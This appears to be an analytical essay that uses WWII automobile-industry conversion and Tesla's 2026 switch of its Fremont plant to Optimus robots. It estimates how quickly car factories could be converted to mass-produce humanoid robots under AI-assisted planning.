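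Reuther's best idea was for the companies to cancel their 1942 models, which would have freed 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make tools and dies for aircraft. The companies went ahead with the models, and those workers spent much of 1941 making dies for cars that would be in production for only a few months. Car makers still use the same kind of workers to develop new models, so a conversion to robots could start faster if they stopped developing new cars some time before they stopped building the old ones.

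## What held conversion back, and what the War Production Board changed

Scott Alexander's factor of three is based on the assumptions that the wartime conversion was badly run and that a better planner could have finished much sooner. The first assumption has good support. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, thinks that a more efficient mobilisation would have produced more munitions sooner and might have shortened the war.

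How much the War Production Board could speed up conversion depended on what had caused the delays. Some arose because nobody with enough authority had yet chosen to act. Others came from poor coordination, when the right machine, drawing or worker existed but wasn't where it was needed. The rest were physical, such as the time it takes to cut a die or teach a welder to work in stainless steel. Better planning would help least with the physical delays.

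The fullest record of the problems at the moment of conversion comes from the War Production Board's conference of 13 February 1942, three days after the last Ford left the line. Officials spent the day explaining conversion to trade magazine editors, hoping the editors would push reluctant manufacturers. That gave the officials a motive to blame delay on a lack of will, so their admissions of shortages that will could not fix deserve more trust.

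### Decisions that came late

Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, told the board's conference that the country had wasted its "golden months" before Pearl Harbor. It could have expanded steel, copper and chemical production then, but many managers feared being left with too much capacity after the war. Nelson thought there were ten "silver months" left in 1942, too few to install much new machinery, so the country would have to get more out of the machines it had.

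The government had hesitated as well. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but over the next hundred days the services ordered 343, while Congress debated profit limits and tax relief for new plants. Roosevelt then split the leadership of OPM, the WPB's predecessor, between Knudsen and Sidney Hillman, a union leader. The WPB instead had one chairman, who had the final say over war production. Gropman points out that Washington set up its first agency to study mobilisation in August 1939 but didn't set up its last supervisory one, the Office of War Mobilization, until May 1943.

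These delays also made the later physical shortages worse. At the War Production Board conference, Colonel Frank McSherry, who worked on labour supply, said that Ford alone needed six million hours of work by toolmakers and jig makers to convert its plants, or 3,000 people for a year. At the same rate, the 12,000 to 15,000 mechanics whom Reuther had wanted to free by cancelling the 1942 models would have supplied 12 to 15 million hours in six months, at least twice what Ford needed. Rejecting the idea in 1941 therefore left the industry without much of the labour it was short of in 1942.

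Britain made its decision earlier. Sir Clive Baillieu, head of the British Raw Materials Mission, told the War Production Board conference that Britain's car industry turned two-thirds of its capacity to war work in the first 11 months of the war. The remaining third kept making cars, to use up parts and keep the workforce together, until August 1940, when the whole industry was on war work. The two-thirds figure, like the American figure of 95.1%, is only a share of activity.

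British car plants were also easier to convert. According to the U.S. government's pamphlet *Conversion*, British companies made fewer cars and standardised them less, so it had never been worthwhile for them to buy as many single-purpose machines. American plants probably could not have matched Britain's pace even if Washington had decided to convert them in 1939.

Late decisions explain much of the national delay but little of the three years that Alexander started from. Twenty-one months passed between Germany's attack in the west in May 1940 and the end of car production. But Ford's 39 months at Willow Run began after the government had asked for bombers, and the 24 months at General Motors' aircraft division began after Pearl Harbor. A planner that made every decision instantly would have started these projects earlier but would not have made them much shorter, except by easing the shortages.

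### Too few machine tools and toolmakers

Philip Reed, who ran the War Production Board's industry branches, told the board's conference that conversion would have to manage with practically no additional machine tools of the critical types. Machine-tool makers were about to produce a huge number in 1942, but other war plants had already claimed them all, and the country would still be "way short". Most tools in civilian plants didn't suit war work, so officials would have to combine equipment from different companies to make one usable unit.

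According to an estimate in the U.S. government's pamphlet, about a quarter of the car industry's facilities already made military trucks, jeeps and similar vehicles. Another quarter consisted of specialised machinery that no war plant could use. The remaining half needed extensive retooling, plus extra machines for the operations it lacked, before it could start production. At most three-quarters of the industry was therefore usable, close to Taub's upper figure of 70%, and only a quarter was usable more or less as it stood.

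Retooling the rest took skilled labour that several programmes wanted at once. McSherry mentioned a West Coast aircraft company that was trying to hire 450 tool and die makers in Detroit because it couldn't make jigs for the B-17 bomber without them. Willow Run needed the same workers. Another War Production Board speaker said one plant had used two million hours of tool-room work to get ready for production. The companies also built many of their first tanks in their own tool rooms, which left their toolmakers less time to make the tools for volume production.

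This shortage was physical, but more people could shorten it. Six million hours of toolmaking takes 3,000 people a year, or 12,000 people three months if enough of the jobs can run side by side. A tyre company that made mounts for anti-aircraft guns spent six to eight weeks teaching young men to operate a single machine, then put 10 to 12 of them alongside each toolmaker. McSherry said that production rose almost in proportion to the number of people. At Lockheed, the aircraft maker, each toolmaker instructed six to ten others.

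Both cases support the forecasters' claim that AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and headsets, because the toolmakers were in effect doing the same in person. A maker of surgical instruments expected to need a year to train women to make lamps the size of a grain of wheat. With help from the board's training branch, it was shipping lamps made by beginners after three months. Officials chose to tell these success stories, and operating one machine is much easier than designing a die. Still, an AI that could instruct thousands of people at once would have reduced this shortage considerably.

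Designers could also change a part so that it no longer needed the scarce machines. C. A. Woodruff, the head of the board's conversion unit for subcontractors, described a manufacturer of frames for women's handbags who wanted war work. The Army needed a part for loading a rapid-fire gun, but it was made from a casting that had to be milled and ground, and the manufacturer had no machines for either. He redesigned it in pressed steel so that he could make it on his presses. The new part weighed half as much and passed the Army's test. Woodruff told the War Production Board conference that the country generally had twenty times as much punch-press capacity as it could use. Redesigning a part for presses therefore eased the shortage of milling machines by using idle equipment.

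British plants did the same. Charles Hitch, an economic adviser to the American envoy in London, reported that factories used to working cold metal were making mines that other firms had always made from hot metal. He thought civilian firms could make most weapon components with civilian techniques, given the right design and enough ingenuity. This is the best wartime evidence for the idea that superintelligences could save time by designing robots around existing machines. But a bracket or a gun part is easier to redesign this way than a precision gear, which needs its fine tolerance to work.

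### Metals, design changes and workers

Metals were short for two reasons. The country had too little capacity to make steel, copper and aluminium, and new steel mills couldn't be built in a few months. It also allocated the metal it had badly. A tank couldn't be finished if steel went to its hull but not its tracks, as happened in late 1942 when tracks ran short.

Some design changes came from poor communication, as with Consolidated's obsolete drawings, and others were responses to combat that nobody could have planned for. The burden also varied with the product. James Knowlson, who ran the WPB's Division of Industry Operations, had a factory in Chicago that had become a leading producer of fuses. He told the board's conference that the Army and Navy had sent him good drawings and made very few changes. A humanoid robot would be more like a bomber than a fuse, which is a small product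 with a settled design.

Almost every trade was short of workers. McSherry estimated that war industry needed ten million more people by the end of 1942, while the armed forces took 2.2 million out of the labour market. He expected 37% of the new jobs to need skilled workers. Experienced workers also had to learn new skills. At car-body companies that took on aircraft exhaust work, skilled welders needed three to six weeks to qualify on stainless steel.

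Seniority rules slowed the movement of workers between plants. A car worker who took a job in a war plant could lose his right to return to his old employer, and the employer could call him back just after the war plant had trained him. Unions and car companies met for about three weeks to work out an agreement that protected a worker's seniority while he was away. Its terms show that workers hadn't moved because they had reasonable fears about their jobs after the war, which better logistics wouldn't have removed. In AI 2027, the equivalent inducement to move is high pay in the special economic zones.

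### What the War Production Board did

The board's first and simplest measure was to halt car production. This took the decision away from the companies and freed workers, floor space and machines, but it didn't give the plants anything else to make.

To find them work, Nelson and Reed set up a branch for each industry, starting with cars, and staffed many of them with people who came from that industry. Each branch had one chief, who answered to Nelson through a single line of authority and could act without taking every proposal through a series of committees. The chief was responsible for everything that affected the industry, including its conversion, its materials and its labour. Reed explained to the War Production Board conference how a branch chief was supposed to proceed:

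1. Estimate the smallest amount of the industry's normal product that the armed forces and civilians needed.
2. Count the stocks that manufacturers and shops already held, and work out how long they would last.
3. Compare the need with the industry's capacity, to see how many machines a curtailment would free.
4. Decide whether every company should go on at a reduced rate or whether a few should make the whole amount while the others converted.
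5. Examine the freed machines and choose the weapon or part that would need the fewest new tools.

Rifle and pistol makers lacked milling machines, the less common profiling machines, and workers used to fairly precise work. Typewriter plants had all three, so officials were preparing to curtail typewriter production to free the equipment.

The board was still experimenting with the new procedure. In the week before the conference, it had invited four industries to Washington to hear what the armed forces wanted and to look at drawings of parts. Reed admitted that the meetings had achieved far less than the board had hoped. He also found it strange that some companies had more war orders than they could handle while others, with equally capable people, went home discouraged because nobody could tell them what to make.

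One reason was that the WPB didn't control the orders. "We don't let contracts," Reed told an editor who complained that orders came too late for companies to plan. The Army and Navy chose the weapons, negotiated with manufacturers and signed the contracts. The board could only bring the two sides together. It could close a plant's civilian business but couldn't guarantee a war order to replace it. The services also had good reason to return to large companies that had already delivered. Reed thought this was the quickest way to get results at first, but it left smaller plants idle.

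Timing was a related problem. Reed wanted each company to present a conversion schedule, have the board's experts confirm that nobody could do it faster, and keep making civilian goods from materials in stock until the war work was ready. This would have kept the workforce together, as the last third of Britain's car capacity did. But few companies had brought him a careful schedule, and the car makers had to stop whether or not their next product was ready. Better planning could have avoided much of this idle time, because a company can have most of its new dies made while the old product is still in production, if they are ordered early enough.

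Subcontracting was the board's main way to use machines that didn't make up a complete factory. A big manufacturer, the prime contractor, took responsibility for the whole weapon and had smaller shops make parts for it. According to the U.S. government's pamphlet, one motor company did only 7% of the work on its automatic guns in its own plant. An axle company had raised its output by 400% with almost no new building or tooling. Knowlson's own firm, which made small parts for aircraft engines, found 64 subcontractors in three weeks.

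The board tried to speed up this search through 116 field offices, 32 of which published bulletins of the jobs available in their area. Hitch reported that in Britain, each local exchange tracked the machine-tool load of 500 to 1,000 firms and matched firms that had too much work with firms that had too little. The London exchanges had cleared thousands of bottlenecks, most of them small.

Hitch was less sure that central planning would have done better overall. The British government mostly gave large companies more orders than they could fill and left them to find subcontractors. Some sent agents around the country in cars full of sample parts. He conceded that this wasted capacity and transport, but thought that organising it all from the centre might have been disastrously slow. He was doubting what civil servants could do with paper records. A system with current data on every machine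 shop's tools, skills and workload could match orders to shops almost at once, so this is one of the clearest cases where AI should help.

Matching orders to the available metal took the board longest. At the conference Knowlson said that a committee of the Army, Navy, Maritime Commission, WPB and the agency that supplied the Allies was only beginning to weigh its members' needs against each other. At that stage the board mainly gave orders priority ratings to decide which came first. But officials could give high ratings to more orders than there was metal to fill, so companies held certificates for steel that didn't exist.

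The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942, replaced this with fixed allotments of steel, copper and aluminium. Each agency stated how much its programme needed each quarter, and the board divided the expected supply among them. The agencies divided their shares among prime contractors, who passed part on to subcontractors. An agency that wanted more tanks than its steel would cover had to cut something else. The armed forces kept control over contracts, but the board now controlled how much metal those contracts could use.

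The plan took full effect only in July 1943, 17 months after the last civilian cars were made. American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, so most of its growth came under cruder systems. Nobody can say how much faster output would have grown with the plan in place from the start, because new plants were also reaching full operation in 1943. But a planner with good data could have set up something like it in weeks.

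### How much better the plants could have run

Nelson also thought that working plants were wasting time. Few ran second and third shifts, and he told the War Production Board conference that longer hours were the best way to raise output immediately. One of the editors said a senior defence official had estimated that better management could raise output by as much as 25% with existing facilities. Nelson agreed, but called this a generalisation and said most managers were good without being "superlative". George Mulligan, who looked for plants that could make tank parts, said some companies with thousands of workers almost boasted of weak management to avoid a difficult job.

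A 25% gain is useful but far short of a factor of three. It would shorten a 12-month production job to a little under ten months. The figure was also a guess, and it covered plants that already had their tools.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of the aircraft industry, provides better evidence. It uses the monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 204 production lines, each line being one aircraft model at one plant. They record the hours of labour in the last aircraft finished each month, the floor space in use and the number of people on each shift.

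The government sent more orders to the plants that it expected to do well, so a link between larger orders and rising productivity would not show that the orders caused the gains. Ilzetzki dealt with this by using changes in military strategy. Commanders decided how many bombers, fighters or transport aircraft they needed according to the course of the war, so he predicted the orders for each line from the output of all the other lines that made the same broad type. If a fighter line got busier because commanders needed more fighters, any later gain in its productivity was probably an effect of the extra demand.

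He found that a 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was about the same after he allowed for floor space and for how intensively the plant used it. If the relationship holds for larger changes, a line whose orders doubled would raise its output per hour by

2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26%.

For the same increase in demand, output per hour rose about 60% more in plants that were already working long hours at the start of the war than in less busy plants. Ilzetzki argues that plants near their limit had to find better methods, whereas plants with spare capacity could add shifts. The busy plants moved from building aircraft one at a time to line production, and within six months of a rise in demand they shifted about 10% of their working hours to other plants. They were also better at keeping absenteeism down.

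The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Ilzetzki (2021), in slides on the same research, put the gain at 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand, so doubling demand would bring a gain of about 15%. The published article, Ilzetzki (2024), still finds that the gains were concentrated in plants with tighter limits.

Manufacturing as a whole did much worse. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, its output per combined unit of labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 11% in all. This is compatible with Ilzetzki's finding because Ilzetzki compares aircraft lines with one another. Most of those lines belonged to companies that were making more of a product they already knew. The figure for all manufacturing is more relevant to a converted car plant because it includes companies that had to change products,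 although it mixes the effects of conversion with those of shortages and inexperienced workers.

Ilzetzki's results partly support the forecasters. The busy plants found improvements that had been available all along, but only when they had no easier way to meet their orders. A superintelligent manager could have introduced line production from the first month without that pressure. But these gains came in plants that already had buildings, tools and a product. The data also show that new floor space typically came into use about nine months after an aircraft company spent money on it, even in an emergency and with the government paying for most of the construction.

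A shortage of workers limited the hours that plants ran. Ilzetzki measures the hours people worked in a plant as a share of what they would have worked if its busiest shift had run day and night. The typical aircraft plant reached 52% at the end of 1942, against about 35% in peacetime, and the figure then fell. Nelson was right that there was room for more, but filling the night shifts would have taken hundreds of thousands of extra workers when McSherry was already looking for ten million. Robots could eventually work those shifts, once plants had made enough of them.

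### What better planning could have saved

The table sorts the causes by kind and gives a judgement on each.

| Cause of delay | Kind | What a superintelligent planner could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Companies went on making cars in 1940–41 | Decision | Removed nearly all of it, given the authority to stop the lines |
| Idle machines and firms without orders | Coordination | Removed most of it |
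| Poor drawings and methods that other firms already knew | Coordination | Removed most of it |
| Metal going to the wrong orders | Coordination | Removed most of it |
| Design changes | Coordination and physical | Saved the time lost to confusion, but not the changes that came from use |
| Too few toolmakers and machine tools | Physical | Eased it with simpler designs and faster training |
| New workers to train, house and transport | Physical | Shortened the training, but not the building of houses and roads |
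| Too little capacity for steel, copper and aluminium | Physical | Saved little once the shortage had begun |

Reed said that any company with a war contract had to show its methods to any other company that needed them. The first companies to make a gun had so many visitors that they asked whether they should be training other contractors or producing. Copies of an AI could give every plant the same knowledge without taking engineers away from production.

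Even so, correcting wartime mistakes would probably not have made an individual plant three times as fast. The largest mistake was the late decision to stop making cars, but most of that delay came before or overlapped with the time that Ford and General Motors took. Hotton's estimate of the delay from bad drawings is about a sixth of Willow Run's 39 months. The 25% from better management and the gains in Ilzetzki's study are estimates of output from plants that were already running, and they may overlap. Together, these corrections could have saved perhaps a third of the total time, but not two-thirds.

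The rest of Alexander's factor would have to come from doing the physical work faster than competent people did it then. A superintelligence might manage some of that. It could design most parts for idle presses, as the handbag manufacturer did with one part, and teach thousands of beginners to run machine tools in weeks. Baillieu gave an example of how wrong experts can be about such work. When Britain needed milling cutters in 1941, it chose a women's shoe factory to make them. Experts thought the factory would be lucky to start production within a year, but it delivered its first batch in 37 days.

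That example has limits, because milling cutters are small and already had a settled design, and Baillieu was describing the time to a first batch. Hitch's examples ranged from a maker of shoe eyelets that switched to aircraft rivets with almost no new equipment to a stove company that kept little except its floor space and its managers. Most car plants switching to robots would fall somewhere between the two. The closer a plant was to the stove company's situation, the more its timetable would depend on how quickly toolmakers and machine-tool companies could supply it. A planner's most useful step might be to order tooling and machine tools before the car lines stop.

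## Recent changeovers of car plants, and a worked estimate for robots

In 2026 Tesla stopped making two car models at its factory in Fremont, California, and began making humanoid robots in the same space, which is close to what the forecasters describe. Within about five and a half months of the last car, it had robots it considered good enough to sell. Press reports in September put output at several hundred a week, against a planned 20,000. Like several of the wartime plants, Fremont made its first unit quickly but was then still far from its planned output.

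### Ventilators in 2020

Car companies changed products even faster during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government feared that hospitals would run out of ventilators. General Motors worked with Ventec, a small company that already made them, at a parts plant in Kokomo, Indiana. GM delivered its first machines in April 2020, about a month after the two companies agreed to work together, and filled a federal order for 30,000 by about the start of September. Ford worked with GE Healthcare to build a simple air-powered ventilator, designed by another firm, at a parts plant a few miles from Willow Run. Ford made 50,000 over roughly the same months, though the government had wanted them in July.

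No wartime plant with a known date reached its full rate that fast. But a ventilator is small enough to build on a bench, and experienced manufacturers had finalized both designs before the car companies got involved. Neither company gave up a car assembly line. They supplied floor space, workers and purchasing staff who could find parts quickly. The closest wartime parallel is Knowlson's factory making fuses from good drawings. A humanoid robot has far more parts, and engineers are still changing its design.

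### The Fremont changeover

Elon Musk announced in late January 2026 that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X, according to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The last cars left the line in early May.

Tesla gave up little production by closing the line. By its own count, the line could make 100,000 cars a year, but in the year to March 2026 the company made only about 50,500 vehicles other than its two best-selling models, including Cybertrucks built in Texas. The owners of busy plants would probably resist conversion, as the car makers did in 1941, unless somebody bought the companies or ordered them to stop making cars.

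Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that clearing the old line took 46 days. The wartime conversions were about as fast. General Motors took eight weeks to clear and refit its aircraft plant at Baltimore, and three and a half months at the larger Tarrytown plant.

The refit is harder to date. 财联社 says workers installed the new equipment within about four months, including dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components. But that report appeared on 2 July, only two months after the last car was built, so the four months must either include preparation before May or describe a plan. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published later in July, lists the robot lines as under construction, with installation still under way. On 21 October Tesla told shareholders that production had started and that these were its first robots built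 to production quality. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reprints the announcement.

Tesla therefore took at most nine months from the announcement to the first production-quality robot. Trenton, the General Motors plant that switched from door handles to Avenger bombers, took ten months to build its first aircraft. Both companies built on earlier design work. Tesla's engineers had been developing the robot, Optimus, for years before January 2026, and General Motors was copying a Grumman design.

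The factory kept its building and many of its people but replaced the production lines. KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine*, a French account of the September press reports, says workers and engineers from the two discontinued cars moved to the robot, along with some from the Model Y. According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla makes almost all of the production equipment itself. 财联社 had earlier described production lines from Germany. Both could be right, because Tesla owns a German company that builds factory automation. Making its own equipment would have kept Tesla out of the kind of queue that left Chrysler's Chicago engine plant short of machine tools in 1943. A dozen companies converting at once couldn't all do the same without many more equipment builders.

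### Announced capacity and robots made

Tesla has announced a capacity hundreds of times its output. The planned capacities come from iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*, an Argentine report on the October results.

| Plant | Announced | Made so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont | 1 million robots a year; 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | Several hundred a week in September 2026, by press reports |
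| Austin, Texas | 10 million a year | None; the factory is under construction |

The output figure comes from The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which reported a roughly tenfold rise in recent months. TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026) relays the details: several dozen robots a week in the second quarter, several hundred by late September, and a goal of 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla was still installing the new lines in July, so they can't have made the second-quarter robots. A smaller pilot line may also have made some of the later ones.

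Tesla hasn't confirmed any of this. Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a French dossier on the company's official statements, noted on 8 November that Tesla had published no count of robots made. The press figure doesn't separate robots that worked straight away from those that went back for repair. At 400 a week, one reading of "several hundred", Tesla would make about 21,000 a year. That is more than Epoch AI estimates the whole world made in 2025, and about 2% of Fremont's planned rate.

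Most of these robots aren't doing useful work yet. According to KultureGeek, Tesla uses them mainly for testing, data collection and internal development. Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise tasks and generate training data. At 400 a week, filling the academy would take all of Tesla's output for six months to a year. Superintelligence might need much less practice than Tesla's present software. Otherwise, the robots built early in a conversion would mostly be used for training.

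Ten million of the eleven million robots a year that Tesla has announced would come from the new plant in Austin. Tesla's plan relies much more on new construction than Detroit's plans did in 1941. The company seems to be using the old car line to learn how to make the robot while it builds a factory for high-volume production.

### Hands, automation and a moving design

The robot's hands are the main obstacle to making more robots. The hands and forearms contain more than a hundred small pieces, many of them screws, which workers still fit manually because the automated equipment can't align some of them accurately enough. KultureGeek also reports that some robots need rework as soon as they are finished, and that the touch sensors have been unreliable. Tesla has reportedly designed a replaceable glove that contains the sensors, so that a failed sensor doesn't require replacing the whole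 hand. It expects to introduce the glove in 2027.

Fitting screws by hand wouldn't by itself stop a large programme. Suppose each of a hundred pieces took 30 seconds. A million robots a month would then need

1,000,000 × 100 × 30 seconds ≈ 830,000 hours of work a month,

or about 5,200 people working 160 hours each. Even if the job took ten times as long, 52,000 people could do it, not many more than worked at Willow Run. Eastern Aircraft, the General Motors division that ran Trenton, began with handwork too. But a line designed for automation can't run at its planned speed while people do the machines' work, and handwork doesn't make a sensor last longer.

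General Motors had a worse experience with automation in the 1980s. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) describes the "factory of the future" that the company was creating at Saginaw, Michigan, in 1985. Its robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers, costs ran far over budget, and General Motors eventually shut it down. The same article gives reasons to expect better results now. Engineers can test a production line in simulation before they build it, and they can reprogram robots for new jobs, as Foxconn did when it moved machines from fitting iPhone buttons to installing microchips. Tesla still had trouble with its automated equipment, even though it had access to both simulation and reprogrammable robots.

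Tesla also tooled up before it had settled the design. According to Teslarati, Musk expects engineers to be refining the robot's mechanics, reliability and service life until the end of 2027, more than a year after production began. TradingPedia reports that Tesla will lease its first commercial robots instead of selling them, partly so that it can take them back for mechanical changes. Chrysler had the same problem when it switched to the Sherman tank. Starting early saves time, but the company may have to scrap some of its tools.

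### An estimate in three stages

These cases allow a rough estimate of how long one plant would take. The estimate covers three stages: settling the design, tooling the plant until it makes a first unit, and raising output to the planned rate. Willow Run was built new, so the estimate also uses Trenton, a plant that General Motors converted.

- Design takes 7 months, as it did for the Cadillac-powered M5 tank. That was an adaptation of a tank that already worked, so using the same figure for robots assumes that a good prototype exists.
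- Tooling takes 20 months at Willow Run and 10 at Trenton, counted to the first aircraft.
- The ramp takes 19 months at Willow Run and 14 at Trenton. The Trenton figure is less certain, because it relies on a peak that General Motors had scheduled for early 1944.

The table shows the results of these inputs at three speeds, in months. "Three times" divides the length of every stage by Alexander's factor. "Delays removed" shortens every stage by a third, about the most that better planning seemed likely to save in the 1940s. Applying the same cut to every stage is a simplification.

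| Case | Design | Tooling | Ramp | Total | Total if the design is already settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run, wartime pace | 7 | 20 | 19 | 46 | 39 |
| Willow Run, delays removed | 5 | 13 | 13 | 31 | 26 |
| Willow Run, three times | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| Trenton, wartime pace | 7 | 10 | 14 | 31 | 24 |
| Trenton, delays removed | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 16 |
| Trenton, three times | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

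The only estimate under a year is for Trenton at three times the wartime pace. Dividing Willow Run's time by three gives 13 months with a finished design, and Alexander reaches the same estimate from a slightly longer starting figure. Removing only the avoidable delays gives 16 to 31 months. The lower half of that range probably suits robots better, since they are small enough to build in existing plants.

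Bringing the total down to a year takes a much faster ramp as well as an existing building. Even if designing and tooling had taken no time, the ramp would still have lasted 19 months at Willow Run and 14 at Trenton. Musk expects the ramp at Fremont to take "at least a year, maybe a little more", according to Tesla Mag's French version of his remarks.

Tesla's own schedule is a useful check on the table. Nine months to the first production-quality robot and another 14 to the end of 2027 add up to 23 months, almost the same as Trenton's 24. Tesla plans on roughly the wartime pace even though it has simulation, modern machinery and far better software than anyone had in 1942. The comparison is rough because Tesla isn't working under emergency orders and its planned production rate is far higher than Trenton's. On the other hand, its 23 months is a target, which doesn't account for future mistakes.

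The stages can also overlap, as they have at Fremont. If design and tooling overlapped completely, the last column of the table would apply even to a robot whose design isn't finished, but some tools would need replacing.

The table covers a single plant, but making a million robots a month would take twelve lines of Fremont's planned size. If all twelve start together, they compete for toolmakers and parts. If the same engineers tool the first few lines and then the rest, the second round of tooling adds three months in the fastest case, at Trenton's pace, which pushes the total past a year unless the design is settled first.

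### Counting the doublings

Another way to estimate the time is to count how often world output would have to double:

doublings = log₂(1,000,000 ÷ robots made each month at the start).

Epoch AI's figure of 16,000 humanoids for 2025 comes to about 1,300 a month. Adding 400 a week from Tesla gives about 3,000 a month for late 2026, if no other maker has increased output. That is surely too low, but an error of a factor of two changes the answer by only one doubling, which took 4.2 months at Willow Run during its main rise in output.

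| Starting point | Robots a month | Doublings to a million | Time at Willow Run's rate | Doubling time needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,300 | 9.6 | 40 months | 1.3 months |
| Late 2026, rough guess | 3,000 | 8.4 | 35 months | 1.4 months |
| End of 2027, Epoch AI's projection | 17,000 | 5.9 | 25 months | 2.0 months |
| End of 2027, if Fremont alone meets its target | 87,000 | 3.5 | 15 months | 3.4 months |

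Willow Run's growth rate may be too fast for the upper rows. Ford sustained it for only about three and a half doublings, and growth was slowing by the end. American tank output grew quickly for longer, doubling more than six times between 1940 and 1942, at just under four months per doubling. But much of that growth came from new plants and from starting at an annual total close to zero.

Counting doublings can also overestimate the time needed to expand robot assembly. If a dozen plants start tooling on the same day, they can all begin making robots ten months later, so assembly could jump instead of growing smoothly. The doubling count is more realistic for makers of specialised parts, because they start from a small base and have no similar plants to take over.

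The Economist reports that factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and expected to install 619,000 in 2026. A programme making a million humanoids a month would pass either annual total in under three weeks. In five months it would make more than the 4.7 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024.

### What weight leaves out

Forecasters sometimes compare robots with cars by weight, which makes the goal look easy. The table uses round figures of 60 kg for a humanoid, 16.5 tonnes for an empty B-24, 1.9 tonnes for an average American car or light truck, and about ten million of those vehicles made a year.

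| Product | Units a month | Tonnes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, at the forecast rate | 1,000,000 | 60,000 |
| B-24s at Willow Run, April 1944 | 453 | 7,500 |
| American cars and light trucks | 830,000 | 1,600,000 |

A million robots a month would weigh as much as the output of eight Willow Runs, but only about 4% as much as the American car industry's output. If weight were the right measure, the industry could easily spare the capacity.

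Comparing cars and robots by weight makes the case for robots look stronger than it is. Much of a car's weight is body steel, glass, tyres and seats, which the industry already makes in huge quantities, while much of a robot's weight is in its actuators, which car plants don't make. Musk said on an earnings call, in a transcript published by AllMind, that a maker of electric cars could go to existing suppliers for wheels, mirrors and windscreens, but that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. He thought the difficulty of increasing production was proportional to how many of the parts were new, and that everything on the robot was new.

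If a robot costs as much to make as a small car, a programme making a million robots a month would be comparable to the American car industry in cost, though only one twenty-fifth of it by weight. Teslarati reports that the cost of making an Optimus is heading towards the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. A 60 kg robot that cost as much to make as a car of, say, 1.2 tonnes would cost twenty times as much per kilogram. A million small cars a month would be more vehicles than the whole American industry produces, but the Cybercab is cheap, with orders opening at $29,990 according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), so the two industries would be closer in dollars than in units.

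Counting reducers makes it look harder again, since present supply would cover only about one in 24 of the robots.

Binder would object that the robots needn't look like Optimus. He points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. He argues that a capable AI could do a lot with simple grippers or with tools bolted straight onto an arm. This would remove much of the work that is slowing Fremont, but the arms would still need motors and gears, and he too says that the machine tools for making robots are in short supply.

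Some car suppliers are already moving into robot parts, which supports the forecasters. In September Tesla approved three Chinese car-parts makers, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce Optimus components, according to Teslarati. But KultureGeek notes that Tesla still depends on Chinese suppliers for several components, while the United States has restricted imports of foreign humanoids. The arms race that Alexander expects to speed up the conversion could also cut an American programme off from the firms best prepared to supply it.

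### The length of the ramp

The ramp matters most of the three stages because it is the hardest to start early. A company can finish the design before the changeover begins, and can order tools while the plant is still making the old product, as Tesla seems to have done. But the plant can't practise making ten thousand robots a week until it has made its first few hundred and found out what goes wrong.

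Even if the design is ready and planners have removed the avoidable delays, tooling at Trenton's pace still takes about seven months. That leaves five months of the year for a ramp that took 14 in the war, so the ramp would have to be nearly three times as fast. At Willow Run's pace, tooling alone would take the whole year.

How long the ramp takes depends heavily on how many robots and robot parts the world is already making when superintelligence arrives. In the doubling table, changing the starting point from late 2026 to a Fremont line running at its target rate cuts the time from 35 months to 15, without any speed-up from AI. That target is ambitious. At 20,000 a week, Fremont would make about a million robots a year, five times Epoch AI's projection for the whole world at the end of 2027. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports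 that Musk told shareholders on 3 December to expect a useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, and said that making Optimus in volume was much harder than building prototypes.
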